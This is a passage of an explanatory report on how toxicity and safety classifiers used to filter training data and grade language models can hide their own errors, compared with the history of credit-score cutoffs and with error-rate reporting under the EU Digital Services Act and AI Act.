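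The counts are approximate. One researcher sorted the papers by hand, mostly from the passages around each mention of Perspective. A language model sorted them independently and chose the same category in 80.3% of cases, and a second look at the disagreements changed three labels. Because each paper appears only once in the table, the counts don't show how many papers used Perspective both to filter data and to grade the result. The loop can also span papers, when one team labels a dataset and another uses that dataset as a benchmark years later.

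It is harder to establish how often commercial developers do this. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers didn't release their filtering code. Recent reports often described harm filters in general terms or didn't mention them.

### Why the loop hides errors

In an invented example, a corpus has 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are in African-American English. In both groups, 2% of the sentences are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of those. It wrongly flags 20% of the harmless sentences in African-American English, but only 2% of the other harmless sentences.

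| | African-American English | Other English |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Toxic and flagged | 18 | 162 |
| Harmless but flagged | 196 | 176 |
| Left after filtering | 786 | 8,662 |

A developer who removes the flagged sentences loses 21% of the African-American English and 4% of the rest. A language model trained on what remains has less of the dialect to learn from.

The developer then uses the same classifier to measure how toxic the language model's answers are. The classifier scores only the text the model writes, so if the model misunderstands a question in African-American English and gives a polite but useless answer, the toxicity score is close to 0. If the model writes less of the dialect, its average score improves because the classifier wrongly flags some harmless sentences in it, and the change looks like a safety improvement.

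The effect on a new classifier is easier to calculate. Suppose classifier A learns to copy the flags exactly, while classifier B copies all of them except those on the 196 harmless sentences in African-American English, which it correctly clears.

| | Agreement with the original classifier | Agreement with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 96.1% |
| Classifier B | 98.0% | 98.0% |

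A researcher who grades with the original classifier picks A, which has twice as many errors as B. Only correct labels from another source would show that B is better.

Perspective probably made errors of this kind. Hartmann et al. cite Sap et al. (2019) and Xu et al. (2021) on the over-flagging of African-American English, a pattern that also appears in academic classifiers. They also cite Dias Oliva et al. (2021) and Röttger et al. (2021), who found that LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs were flagged too often. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published that failure and ran a public competition to address it, which Hartmann et al. note is rare for a commercial provider.

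The same researchers report that Perspective often missed hate directed at marginalised groups. A filter with both faults removes harmless text by the people it should protect and leaves in some of the abuse aimed at them. An evaluation of the model that uses the same tool is likely to miss that kind of abuse again.

Using a different grader helps only if it makes different errors. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it may well share Perspective's mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues found a less obvious overlap when they compared their three guards with a list of sexual words that developers have used to filter training data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The word list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, although it ignores context. If developers filter a chatbot's training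 data with that list and then add one of these guards, the guard could block some of the same harmless topics that the filter removed.

An independent grader can also be less accurate than the one it replaces. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly on realistic data, but better than academic models did. Replacing Perspective with one of those models would have broken the loop but might have added more errors than it removed.

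How much harm the loop has done is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues say in their position paper that their account of the loop rests on a literature survey and qualitative evidence. They didn't train models with and without the loop to measure the difference. Their caution about Perspective's unusually well-documented failures applies here too, since a loop built on a closed moderation service could be just as bad and leave outsiders much less evidence.

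### Which texts the filters remove

Filters differ widely in how much text they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this using mentions of people listed in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. They grouped the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. Each of their web samples had about 128,000 such mentions.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
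|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Filtering with Perspective removed very few mentions, at nearly equal rates across the four groups. This is evidence against the strongest claims about its effect on training data, at least at a threshold of 0.8. But people with Wikidata entries are not typical, and the test didn't measure dialect. A filter could keep nearly every news article about a Black musician and still remove many comments by the musician's fans.

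The other two filters removed far more mentions of women. Some of this was probably intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested filters that score a page's quality by its similarity to pages developers consider good. The filter modelled on pages recommended by Reddit users kept 55% of all sentences, but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Using this quality score for safety would have increased the share of flagged sentences in the corpus by about a quarter.

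The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues covered ordinary mentions of identity as well as famous people. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. A list of slurs flagged fewer of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%), because it doesn't include terms for transgender people.

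These rates are high because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't apply to ordinary web text. The gap between the groups could have a legitimate cause, for example if more of the sentences about transgender people came from pornographic websites.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences to see whether people agreed with the flags. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged. The Dolma classifier marked for exclusion a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts, and an annotator objected that removing it would deprive people of health information.

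Those percentages aren't general error rates. The sample included many sentences chosen because filters and guards disagreed on them, and two students can't represent everyone's view of harm. The students also had to consider what would be lost by removing a document from a training set, whereas guards are built to judge conversations. Still, the result suggests that a flag from one of these systems is a poor substitute for a human label.

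### What filtering does to the model

Stranisci and colleagues cite an experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which toxicity filtering reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark performance. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that the filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity. This is a drawback for developers who later want to turn such a model into a guard model.

Filtering toxic text out of training data can make it harder to produce a polite chatbot. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on different mixtures of a relatively clean web corpus and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan posts were more toxic straight after their initial training, but less toxic than the others once the researchers had steered them away from toxicity.

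A developer who graded the models before steering would therefore choose the cleaner corpus, while one who graded them after steering would include some 4chan data. Both could use the same toxicity score and read it correctly. 4chan is an extreme source, so the best mixture for ordinary web text may be different.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biological threats from training data produced models that lacked this knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text didn't give the same lasting protection. The paper suggests that a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, but can be rude or agree to a harmful request without them. It also cites earlier speculation that models sometimes have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. Both explanations are plausible but remain hypotheses.

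Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how precise such a filter has to be. They tried to remove medical ability from language models, as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The extra damage from document filtering comes directly from giving each document a single score, since one bad paragraph can then remove a page of useful text.

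The filter also became more effective as models grew. For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, meaning that training was about as effective there as it would have been with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With enough computing power, the method worked even when many labels were wrong.

Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that an error-prone filter can still remove a model's medical ability, which is useful to developers who want to remove a field of knowledge but have only an imperfect classifier. A toxicity filter that wrongly flags a dialect might similarly remove some of a model's ability to understand the people who speak it, though the experiments did not test dialect.

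## How credit scores changed in use

No one can yet know how decades of reuse will affect safety scores, but consumer credit scores have a much longer history. *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) reports that American banks began scoring loan applicants during the Second World War, when they had lost many skilled credit officers and needed simple instructions for unskilled staff. Mortgage investors, insurers, landlords and employers later adopted the scores, or the records behind them, for their own decisions.

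### What the points mean

The best-known American credit score is FICO, from the company Fair Isaac. According to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008), it ranks borrowers by the probability of a negative credit event, such as a single missed payment or a bankruptcy, in the next two years. The calculation uses a person's credit history, including how much they owe and what types of credit they use, but not their income or assets. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

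Credit scorers usually choose a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. On an invented scale where 620 means odds of 10 to 1 and every 40 points doubles them, the formula is

odds of repayment = 10 × 2^((score − 620)/40)

and the probability of default is 1/(1 + odds). Apart from the direction, the points are a rescaled version of the raw value z that a toxicity classifier puts through the sigmoid function. The last column of the table shows what happens if a recession halves the odds at every score.

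| Score | Odds of repayment, normal year | Default rate, normal year | Default rate, recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 620 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 660 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 700 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The borrowers keep the same order in the recession, but a lender that keeps its cutoff at 620 now accepts people with a 16.7% risk of default. It would have to raise the cutoff to 660 to return to the old limit of 9.1%. A fixed cutoff can also exclude many more people than before. Rona-Tas reports that 15% of the population scored below 600 before 2008 and 25% afterwards.

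The same score also goes with different risks for different loans, because it describes the borrower, not the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities, adjust their prices for this. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) lists the fees it charged in early September 2026. For a borrower with a FICO score of 650, the basic fee on a long-term loan to buy a home was zero if the loan was at most 60% of the home's value, and 2.25% of the loan if it was between 75% and 80%. If the borrower already owned the home and wanted to take cash out of it, the fee at 75% to 80% was 5.125%. These fees aren't default rates, and Fannie Mae waives them for some groups for policy reasons, but the company has long experience of mortgage defaults and evidently doesn't treat 650 as one level of risk.

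### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted FICO scores in 1995 and, in their guidelines, warned lenders against borrowers who scored below 620. Economists later disagreed about how the 620 threshold affected lending.

In a 2010 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Keys and colleagues used the cutoff to test whether lenders become careless when they can easily sell their loans. A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to learn things the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. Economists call this soft information, because the lender can't prove it to anyone else. Investors buy loans based on hard information, such as the score. If investors prefer scores of at least 620, a lender can sell the loan of a borrower who scores 621 more easily than that of a borrower who scores 619, so it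 has less reason to look closely at the borrower with the higher score.

These two borrowers are almost equally risky on paper, so a clear difference in their defaults probably comes from how lenders treat them. The researchers looked for such a difference in more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, concentrating on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers give little proof of income or assets. Investors had bought more than twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, even though they should have been slightly safer. The gap was 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

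Two other results supported the explanation. For loans with full documentation, Keys and colleagues found a similar cutoff at 600, where the number of resold loans doubled but defaults hardly changed. Full documentation leaves a lender less to discover, so carelessness should matter less. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003, which affected how easily lenders could sell loans. While the states strictly enforced these laws, the gaps at 620 in both the number of loans and the default rate shrank, then returned soon after repeal.

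Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, defend a different explanation, which they first proposed in 2009. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to use cutoffs long before private investors bought many mortgages, and common underwriting software then spread the 620 cutoff. A closer look at an applicant costs about the same whatever the score, so lenders had good reason to look closely only at applicants below a fixed score. This alone can produce the pattern that Keys and colleagues found, as an invented example shows.

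| | Score of 619 | Score of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would default | 10 | 10 |
| Loans made | 50, after a close look | 100 |
| Defaults | 3 (6%) | 10 (10%) |
| Loans sold, at 90% of loans made | 45 | 90 |

The number of resold loans doubled at a credit score of 620, and the default rate jumped. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only resold loans, so they couldn't calculate the share of loans that lenders sold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders had kept. They found that the default rate jumped at 620 but the resale rate did not, both among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and among low-documentation loans. Lenders therefore had the same incentive to be careful just above 620 as just below it.

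Keys and colleagues answered that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two markets, one where private investors bought loans and one where the two government-sponsored companies did. In their view, only private investors applied the 620 rule, and only to low-documentation loans. When they separated the markets, they found jumps in resale and default only among low-documentation loans in the private market.

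Bubb and Kaufman gave several replies:

- Defaults jumped at score cutoffs without a matching jump in resale even in samples that didn't mix the markets. These included loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, loans too large for them to buy, and loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed.
- The markets weren't separate. Of the loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for the two companies, 18% had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.
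- The resale effect was too small. In one lender's data, Keys and colleagues estimated that the resale rate rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from a base of over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Each additional point of resale would have had to cause almost six points of default.
- The state laws were a poor test because they also aimed to prevent defaults directly. Georgia, for example, required counselling before some loans.
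- Low documentation is itself a sign of light screening, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at 620. Looking only at those loans can therefore bias the comparison.

The history of the cutoff also fits their account better. The gap at 620 grew from the late 1990s until at least 2010, although private resale peaked in 2005 and 2006 and then almost disappeared. On this evidence, the jump in defaults at 620 doesn't show that resale made lenders careless. Resale may still have had that effect, because lenders who expected to sell almost all their loans may have been equally careless on both sides of the cutoff.

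In both explanations, a cutoff adopted by large institutions changed how lenders treated people near it. Among the loans that lenders made, borrowers with a score of 620 then defaulted more often than those with 619, although the same formula produced both scores. A forum could see the same effect when it tests a toxicity score. If moderators read every comment above 0.8 and remove the bad ones, the comments still online at 0.81 may be less harmful than those at 0.79. An analyst who looked only at published comments might conclude that the model ranks them badly.

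### Default models and the growth of resale

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) tested the effect of resale without relying on the 620 cutoff. It used data from 1997 to 2006 on subprime mortgages, which are expensive loans to riskier borrowers. According to the study by Keys and colleagues, which Seru and Vig also worked on, the resold share of subprime lending grew from less than 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

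In 1997, the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in mortgage interest rates. By 2006, these two factors explained almost 50%. Borrowers with the same score also came to pay more similar rates, which suggests that lenders were using less other information.

A statistical model of default fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders resold relatively few, predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 onwards. Its errors grew as lenders resold more loans.

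In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants have the same score and want the same loan. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, and 20 have insecure jobs and a 30% risk. A lender that plans to keep its loans asks about jobs and lends only to the 80, so four of them default, or 5%. A lender that plans to sell its loans doesn't ask about jobs and lends to all 100, so ten default, or 10%. A model fitted to the first lender's loans predicts a 5% default rate for the second lender's, half the true rate. The lender's behaviour has changed, while the scoring formula and the applicants have stayed the same. Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that statistical relationships can break down when people change how they act.

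If this explanation is right, the errors should be largest where soft information matters most. Rajan and colleagues found larger errors for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and smaller errors for loans with full documentation. They also fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the earliest years and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before resale had grown so much. The average error was close to zero.

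Falling house prices probably don't explain all of the error, because the model also predicted too few defaults for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained after the researchers repeatedly re-estimated the model on more recent loans and included the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan. This is good evidence that something about lending had changed, but it can't completely isolate the effect of resale. Loan terms and competition between lenders changed in the same years, and a state's average price may not show a collapse in one city.

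A moderation team could cause the same failure. Suppose a forum tests a toxicity score on comments from which its moderators have already removed most of the veiled threats the model can't recognise. The remaining low-scoring comments are nearly all harmless, so the forum relies on the score and stops the human checks. Veiled threats then stay online with the same low scores, and the test results no longer apply.

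### Credit scores outside lending

Rona-Tas borrows the term "off-label use" from medicine for any use of credit ratings other than helping lenders predict repayment. Some of his examples involve the score itself, and others involve the credit records it comes from. The difference matters because an organisation that has the records can fit a new model to the outcome it cares about.

| User | What it receives | What it wants to predict | Evidence Rona-Tas reports |
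|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurers | Credit records, turned into an insurance score | Future claims | A correlation with claims |
| Landlords | Credit reports or special tenant scores | Missed rent and other trouble | Plausible reasons but no test |
| Employers | Credit reports | Theft, reliability and job performance | Weak or none for job performance |

More than 90% of American car insurers used credit history in some way when Rona-Tas wrote. Employers became more interested in it after a 1988 law banned most lie-detector tests in hiring. In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% checked the credit of at least some candidates, and 13% did so for every job.

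Insurers reply that credit history predicts claims, apparently better than a driver's record of accidents. They also say that official driving records miss 10% to 20% of traffic violations. Rona-Tas doubts their explanation that people who pay their debts drive more carefully. Poorer people may claim for small repairs that richer people pay for themselves, in which case the insurance score partly measures poverty. He adds that many studies correlate averages for large groups, which makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for individuals.

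These objections cast more doubt on the insurers' explanation of why the score works than on their evidence that it works. An insurer pays for claims, so a score that predicts claims is useful to it even if drivers with low scores have no more accidents than anyone else. Whether it is fair to charge people more because they can't afford a small repair is a separate question. Employers have a weaker defence, since they generally look at an applicant's record of debts without evidence that it predicts how well the person will work.

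Rona-Tas describes two ways off-label use can do harm even if each user acts sensibly. One is what he calls error propagation. If a credit bureau records someone else's unpaid bill under a person's name, every score based on that record contains the mistake, even if each user weights the information differently. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study he cites, 21% of consumers found errors that led to a change in their records. For 13% the score changed, and 5% moved to a better risk tier, enough to matter for future borrowing.

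A bank with thousands of customers can tolerate errors that cancel out on average, but those errors still harm the people with faulty records. Suppose a lender, an insurer and a landlord each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, only about one good applicant in 8,000 is rejected by all three. If all the errors come from the same faulty records, one in 20 is rejected by all three. Checks in an agent pipeline that share a weakness also fail together.

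His other mechanism is performativity, in which a score helps to cause what it predicts. A low score leads to a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and a missed payment then lowers the score further. Off-label use can make repayment even harder, because the same person may also pay more for insurance or fail to get a job.

Testing the score against actual defaults would not reveal the problem. Suppose an error gives 100 reliable borrowers a score that implies a 12% risk of default. Five of them would default at a normal interest rate, but 12 default at the higher rate lenders charge them because of the score, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. Rona-Tas points out that this feedback can make ratings more accurate while making society worse off.

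He acknowledges that the evidence for performativity is much weaker than the evidence for errors. Risky borrowers are more willing to accept bad terms, so a link between high rates and defaults doesn't by itself show that the rates caused the defaults. The best study he cites, by Karlan and Zinman (2009), avoided this problem by assigning loan terms at random and found that higher rates and faster repayment schedules increased defaults. That supports one step of the loop, but no study he reviews measured the whole loop through insurance, housing and work. Help from relatives or a lenient landlord can also break it. The loop becomes tighter when credit products directly include the results of other decisions. Equifax, one of the three large credit bureaus, bought a payroll-data company in 2007 and later sold lenders a rating product that combined credit history with income and wealth.

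### New scores and old cutoffs in 2025 and 2026

On 16 November 2025, Fannie Mae dropped the part of the 620 rule that applied to its automated system, Desktop Underwriter. The system had required a minimum credit score of 620, or an average of 620 if several people borrowed together, but now assesses a range of risk factors without a minimum score, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

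Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score only for loans assessed automatically, and it still uses scores in other ways. Its *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) describes credit scores as "not an integral part" of the automated assessment, because the system analyses the credit report itself. Lenders must still request scores for each borrower, and the scores still affect the fees. Manually assessed loans still require a minimum score of 620 if they are fixed-rate and 640 if they are adjustable-rate. WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reports an underwriters' association's warning that lenders now have to judge more of the risk themselves, but also one expert's view that this was mainly a back-end change. Lenders can also set their own minimums, so some borrowers may still meet a cutoff of 620.

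The other change came in April 2026, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac approved a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three credit bureaus own. They also approved a newer FICO model called 10T, but it was still not available for loans sold to Fannie Mae by November. At first, only selected lenders could use VantageScore. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator ordered an end to that limit in September, according to *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Liezel Once, 2026). Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37% of the conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter that month already included a VantageScore.

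At first, Fannie Mae used different price bands for the new score. In the price list of 9 September, each VantageScore band was 20 points higher than the FICO band with the same fee.

| Fee on a long-term purchase loan of 75% to 80% of the home's value | FICO | VantageScore 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875% | 740–759 | 760–779 |
| 1.375% | 700–719 | 720–739 |
| 1.875% | 660–679 | 680–699 |
| 2.75% | 639 or less | 659 or less |

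Three weeks later, the company changed its approach. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists a 30 September update and describes the policy as an "alignment" of the fees for the two scores. Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, calls the new pricing unified. If this means both scores now use the same bands, the fees no longer reflect the 20-point difference.

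The same question applies to the minimum for manual loans. Since 4 November, lenders have been able to use either score for these loans, and Fannie Mae's general requirements list minimums of 620 and 640, with no separate figures for VantageScore. But in September's price list, the company treated a VantageScore of 640 like a FICO score of 620 when it set fees for loans with reduced mortgage insurance. By that conversion, a VantageScore of 620 corresponds to a FICO score of 600. On the invented scale from earlier, a drop from 620 to 600 raises the risk of default from 9.1% to 12.4%. The conversion was a pricing decision and may not match the real difference in risk, and Fannie Mae's more detailed eligibility rules also limit which loans qualify. Still, Fannie Mae appears to have applied the old number to a new scale, just as the 0.6 threshold was carried over from Perspective to Detoxify.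 Fannie Mae will revise the manual minimums again in February 2027.

Letting lenders choose between scores creates another problem, even if both use the right scale. In an invented example from The Mortgage Reports, a website for home buyers, an applicant has a FICO score of 612 and a VantageScore of 628, so only the VantageScore meets the lender's minimum of 620. Lenders who routinely use the higher score will tend to pick the one that errs in the borrower's favour. If each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the higher score would be about 11 points too high on average. The real effect should be smaller, because both scores use the same credit records and share some of their errors.

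The mortgage industry has handled the switch more carefully than many users of safety scores. Fannie Mae requires a special code on every loan with a VantageScore, so analysts can later tell VantageScores from classic FICO scores. The OpenTelemetry fields for safety scores don't allow analysts to separate scores this way. Fannie Mae also added new factors for these loans to the rules that determine how many assets mortgage insurers must hold (*Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01*, 2026). For loans that go to private investors, lenders have typically supplied the new scores alongside classic FICO scores, according to Sinnock's *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS* (2026). Investors who receive both can compare the scales on the same borrowers before they know which loans will default.

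### Where the comparison with safety scores ends

People can respond to a safety score much faster than to a credit score. Keys and colleagues cite Fair Isaac's estimate that a borrower needs three to six months to improve a FICO score. Someone trying to get past a guard model can reword a prompt and retry within seconds. Credit cutoffs may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly attackers would adapt to a safety threshold.

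The larger difference is that loans have recorded outcomes. The definition of default may vary, but once a lender has chosen one, the payment record shows whether a borrower defaulted. Rajan and colleagues could show that a model had failed because they knew which later borrowers had defaulted. Credit data also have a gap, because an applicant whom every lender rejects never gets the chance to repay.

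For a toxicity score, the gap is usually much larger. A forum that deletes a comment never finds out whether it would have driven someone away, and if the forum publishes the comment and a reader leaves, it may have no record of why. The forum can ask people to label a sample, but a label is an opinion about the text, and Vidgen and colleagues' five experienced annotators differed widely on the same tweets. Some safety scores can be tested against an outcome, such as whether a payment turned out to be fraudulent or an agent sent a refund to the wrong account. Many others could be wrong for years because no event comparable to a loan default would reveal the error.

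## Safety scores in compliance reports and in law

A company that can't observe harm directly often publishes the share of items its classifier scored above a threshold as its rate of harm. In the example with 10,000 requests, the detector flagged 670, so the published rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. If human reviewers first removed the false positives, the published rate would be 1.8%, because they would never see the 20 harmful requests that the detector missed.

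### Correcting the flag rate

Some flags are correct detections and the rest are false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides gives

flag rate − false-alarm rate = prevalence × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

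Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%, the true rate.

The correction works only if both error rates are right for the traffic being measured. Suppose the false-alarm rate has drifted to 19.5%, as it did on Weng and colleagues' second benchmark, and nobody has noticed. The flag rate is now 20.9%, and correcting it with the old false-alarm rate of 5% gives a prevalence of 18.7%. The company would report a ninefold rise in harm even though its users had not changed.

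Much smaller errors also matter when harm is rare. In every row of this table, the true prevalence is 2%, the detection rate is 90%, and the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Actual false-alarm rate | Flag rate | "Corrected" prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7% | −0.3% |
| 4% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| 19.5% | 20.9% | 18.7% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so it at least reveals the mistake. The 0.8% and the 3.2% both look plausible.

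A fall in the detection rate has the opposite effect. If users find new wordings that get past the detector and it catches only 45% of harmful requests, the flag rate drops to 5.8% and the corrected prevalence to 0.9%. The company would then report that harm had halved, although the detector was only catching less of it.

Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many labels. If a company checks 1,000 harmless requests and the detector flags 50, the true rate could be from 3.7% to 6.4%, which puts the corrected prevalence between about 0.4% and 3.5%. Labelling 1,000 random requests and counting the harmful ones would narrow the range to roughly 1% to 3% without any correction. The formula is more useful when a company wants a figure for every month or language and can't label a new sample each time, but old error rates are least reliable in those cases.

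### How a higher threshold improves the figure

A company can lower its published rate by raising the threshold. Suppose the higher threshold catches 60% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 490 | 49 |
| Published rate of harm | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Precision | 27% | 71% |
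| Harmful requests let through | 20 | 80 |

The published rate falls by three quarters and precision more than doubles. Both changes look like progress, but four times as many harmful requests get through.

The company may have raised its threshold for a good reason, such as to reduce the 490 requests a day it wrongly blocked. But anyone who compares the two published rates would conclude that users had become less harmful. If the company corrects the new flag rate using the error rates for the new threshold, it gets (1.69% − 0.5%) / (60% − 0.5%), which is 2% again. To make that check, a reader needs the threshold and both error rates for each period.

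The reported rate also depends on the denominator. If the 200 harmful requests came from 200 different conversations out of 2,500, the company could report that 8% of conversations were harmful, or 2% of requests. If it counted the 40,000 calls its software made to language models while handling those requests, it could report 0.5%. A new scoring model can also change the figure, as it did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts.

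A reader should be suspicious if the flag rate drops suddenly in the month of a model update, or if it falls while user complaints hold steady or rise. The most direct evidence is a labelled random sample of items that the detector did not flag. In the table, the share of harmful requests among these items rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which a reader could not learn from flag counts.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

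Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires most services that moderate content to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official language, which is sensible given how differently Perspective scored German and other languages.

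A common template for transparency reports under the Digital Services Act has applied since 1 July 2025 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025). The largest platforms report twice a year, and their first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*). The reports give figures for each content category, member state and calendar month, so a reader can at least look for sudden drops.

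The Act itself doesn't define "rate of error", and the detector in the 10,000-request example has at least five.

| Possible "rate of error" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged requests that are harmful | 20 / 9,330 | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests that the detector flags | 490 / 9,800 | 5% |
| All decisions that are wrong | 510 / 10,000 | 5.1% |
| Harmful requests that the detector misses | 20 / 200 | 10% |
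| Flags that are wrong | 490 / 670 | 73% |

The third is what most people mean by an error rate, but it is misleading when harm is rare. A system that never flagged anything would misclassify only the 200 harmful requests, so its error rate would be 2%, less than half the detector's.

Platforms often learn of mistakes from appeals, but the share of appealed decisions that are overturned is another misleading figure. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People mostly dispute decisions they consider unfair, so the 52% is not an error rate for all moderation decisions.

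For example, a platform might remove 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 0.5% of the others do, the platform receives 975 appeals and should lose 500 of them (51%). Its true error rate on removals is 5%, but it would report 0.5% if it counted only successful appeals as errors. Neither error rate includes harmful posts that stayed online.

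The European Commission says the new format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make in areas such as scams or the protection of minors. The counts may be comparable, but a platform with twice as many removals could have twice as many scams, a lower threshold or a better detector. Platforms also submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, which records whether the decision was automated but has no field for the score or threshold.

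Published figures can also change. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and appeared on 1 April, five weeks after the first version. Snap labels both versions and keeps the original available, so researchers who record the version number can later tell which figures they used. Someone who copied a number from the February version without its label may not know about the second.

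### Accuracy and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary toxicity filter for comments isn't on the list.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed (providers) to make those systems appropriately accurate and to state the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 12, the systems must be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems (deployers) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

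These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that postponed this date entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one aim of the delay was to have technical standards ready first. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

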